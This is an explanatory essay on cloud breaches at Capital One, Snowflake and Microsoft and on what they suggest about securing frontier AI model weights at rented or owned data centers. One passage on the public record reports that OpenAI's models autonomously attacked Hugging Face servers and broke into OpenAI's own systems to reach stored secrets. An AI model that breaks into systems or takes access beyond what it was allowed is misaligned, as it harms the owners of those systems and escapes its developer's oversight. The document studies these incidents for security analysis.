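In 2019 a hacker stole credit card application data that Capital One, a US bank, kept on AWS, including information about roughly 100 million people in the US and 6 million in Canada. According to Banking Dive, the hacker was a former AWS employee who exploited a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter that sits in front of a website. AWS makes customers responsible for their firewall settings, so the first failure was in Capital One's part of the system.

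The hacker also used server-side request forgery, a trick that gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon knew or should have known about this weakness and shared some responsibility for the theft (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office). They wrote in their letter that Google had included mandatory protection against the trick since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017 (CRN, *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*). Amazon replied that the trick was only one of several steps and that the hacker could have used another method (quoted by PubKGroup).

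If the senators were right, this is roughly what moral hazard predicts. A provider whose contract makes it pay almost nothing for stolen data has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that customers can guard against themselves. But the contract can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Microsoft now use similar terms and, by the senators' account, had fixed the problem years earlier.

Capital One bore the costs that became public, though Amazon may have paid it something privately. The OCC (2020), a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The fine went to the Treasury, so it is a real example of an outsider collecting a penalty after a breach. Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle, and both companies denied liability (American Banker). Only Capital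 One had to change its security practices.

The lawsuits also suggest how much work it takes to assign blame. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), the victims' lawyers reviewed more than 350,000 documents from the two companies and took 48 depositions. The case then settled before the court decided whether either company was liable. If an intelligence service deleted the logs, investigators would presumably have much less evidence.

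The Snowflake case looks simpler. In 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to get into customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company, in a campaign that affected about 165 organizations. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced the credentials to malware on computers that didn't belong to Snowflake and found no evidence that the thieves got in by breaching Snowflake's own corporate systems. Mandiant blamed poor security at the customer in every case it tracked, according to Computer Weekly. Some accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

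Snowflake had made the same mistake on a small scale, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*. A former employee's demo accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, and someone used stolen credentials to enter them. The accounts held no sensitive data.

The customers were careless, but Snowflake could probably have prevented much of the damage at lower cost than they could by requiring two-factor authentication for every user. Instead, it left each customer to decide whether to require it. At least one customer, the retailer Neiman Marcus, later paid to settle the claims against it in the lawsuits over the breach, and a federal court approved the settlement (US District Court for the District of Montana, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*).

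A developer could lose its weights in much the same way, through an engineer's stolen login. It may help to ask who can set a safe default, as well as who made the mistake. A provider that required more than a password to access frontier weights would remove one way for its clients to be careless, without having to monitor them.

### When one company runs every layer

The two Microsoft cases are more useful for judging how well a single owner secures a system, because Microsoft ran all the layers that failed and state attackers still got in.

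The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the first breach in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and those of more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

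The break-in depended on several mistakes by Microsoft:

1. Microsoft's login system uses secret keys to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft created one of these keys in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021.
2. Staff replaced such keys by hand. In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether, after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no alarm to warn that a key was too old.
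3. Storm-0558 got hold of the 2016 key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when.
4. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts as well.

With the key and the flaw together, the group could get into essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

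The second step is much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of workers with several tasks. Everyone notices an outage, but an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Microsoft gave up the security task to avoid more outages. The Board concluded that Microsoft's corporate culture gave security too little priority. A single owner can put security first, but this case shows that it might not.

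The emails belonged to Microsoft's customers, though, and the Board found that those customers suffered much of the harm. Microsoft controlled every layer but bore only part of the loss. In terms of the moral hazard models, it was a host doing too little to protect others' property. A company guarding its own AI model would have more at stake than Microsoft did.

The Board found that Google, Amazon and Oracle all had protections for their login systems that Microsoft lacked. Google keeps a database of many of the passes it issues, which makes a forged one easier to spot. Google rebuilt its system after attackers stole some of its intellectual property in 2009, and it later linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that theft. This fits the idea that a provider protects shared infrastructure better when its own valuable assets depend on it. But Microsoft had such assets too, so a company's experience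 and management may matter as much as its incentives.

#### Who noticed, and who could tell what happened

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in through an alert it had written itself, called "Big Yellow Taxi". By then, the intruders may have been reading some mail for a month. The alert relied on a log of who opened which emails, and the department had access to that log only because it had bought a more expensive Microsoft license. British victims didn't have the log, which made it harder for the UK's cybersecurity agency to check what Microsoft told it.

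In this case, the host charged its customers extra for the logs they needed to check on it. The Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no charge and keep them for at least six months. The logs should also record when the provider looks at a customer's data. This would let a frontier developer see some of the activity by the provider's staff that is now hidden.

Microsoft had even more trouble finding the cause of the breach than finding the intruders. Its teams investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months, customers who relied on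 the announcement thought they knew how the thieves got the key.

A contract that assigned the loss according to how the thief got in would have been hard to apply here, even though nobody disputed whose systems had failed. A contract based on carelessness might have worked, because the Cyber Safety Review Board found a key overdue for replacement, a missing alarm, and safeguards that other providers had and Microsoft lacked, all without knowing how the theft happened. This is encouraging for the contracts of Hui and colleagues, which depend on how well a firm did its work. But the Board had Microsoft's cooperation and help from US intelligence agencies, which a developer suing its host might not get.

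#### The theft of Microsoft's own secrets

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had entered its corporate email. The US government had previously attributed the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

This is closer to the theft of weights from a single owner, because the source code was Microsoft's own and is a valuable file that a thief can copy. A state got in even though Microsoft had every private reason to protect the code and, as the operator of one of the world's largest clouds, didn't lack skilled staff.

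The case still can't show whether splitting the work between two firms would have been better or worse. The Board mentioned the intrusion as a further sign of weak security at Microsoft but didn't investigate it. Microsoft may also have guarded its source code less strictly than a developer would guard its best model, since thousands of programmers need access to code but very few people need to copy weights.

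A merger can also bring a compromised device into the buyer's network. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on mobile networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and in 2021 the group used the device to enter Microsoft's network. Microsoft suspects, without specific evidence, that this intrusion led to the theft of the key.

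The Board warned that attackers may target a smaller company after a merger is announced but before it is complete. If a cloud provider bought a frontier developer, or the reverse, a state would have an obvious reason to try this. The merged firm would eventually be responsible for all the security work, but it might be most vulnerable while the two networks were being joined.

### The public record on AI developers

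The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that thefts are uncommon. If each theft had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that five thefts all stayed secret.

The best-known AI security incident since then became public in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

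Somebody stealing weights would want stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The models also started inside the developer's part of the system, where few outsiders have access. A cloud provider may find it very hard to tell a developer's misbehaving AI agent from one doing its job, so it can't easily check for this kind of carelessness by the developer.

An intruder could also get into a developer's business systems through software bought from another company. The model weights might stay safe if they had separate defenses. But because the software comes from a third company, a contract between the developer and its cloud provider might not cover such a breach, and owning a data center would not prevent one.

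Public estimates of how secure developers are remain rough, and some come from the developers themselves. Under its ASL-3 standard of May 2025, Anthropic aims for roughly the third of RAND's security levels. In 2024, RAND judged the fifth level, SL5, to be out of reach, and the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that developers were still well short of it in 2026. None of these estimates compares developers that own their data centers with those that rent.

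### Why a direct comparison is so difficult

The most obvious test, counting thefts at developers that rent their data centers and at those that own them, could miss even a twofold difference in risk. Suppose there are three developers of each kind, and that each renter has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, compared with 10% for each owner. Over five years, the renters would suffer three thefts on average and the owners 1.5. But if the public learns of only one theft in ten, there is a 64% chance that it would hear of none.

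Better detection could make the safer group look worse. If thieves stole from 10% of owners and 20% of renters each year, but owners discovered and reported three thefts in ten while renters reported one in ten, the public would hear of thefts from 3% of owners and 2% of renters. Someone who counted only the reported thefts would conclude that renting was safer.

The developers differ in many other ways. Google has long run data centers and dealt with state hackers. If it turned out to guard its weights better, that might be because it owns its infrastructure, or because it learned from the 2009 attack. A developer may also own some of its data centers and rent others, and the same host may protect one client's machines more strictly than another's.

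Researchers could measure security work directly, as Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues did for websites, instead of waiting for thefts. But outsiders can't scan a frontier developer's internal network for outdated software, and neither the developer nor its host has much reason to publish its own test results, which might help a thief.
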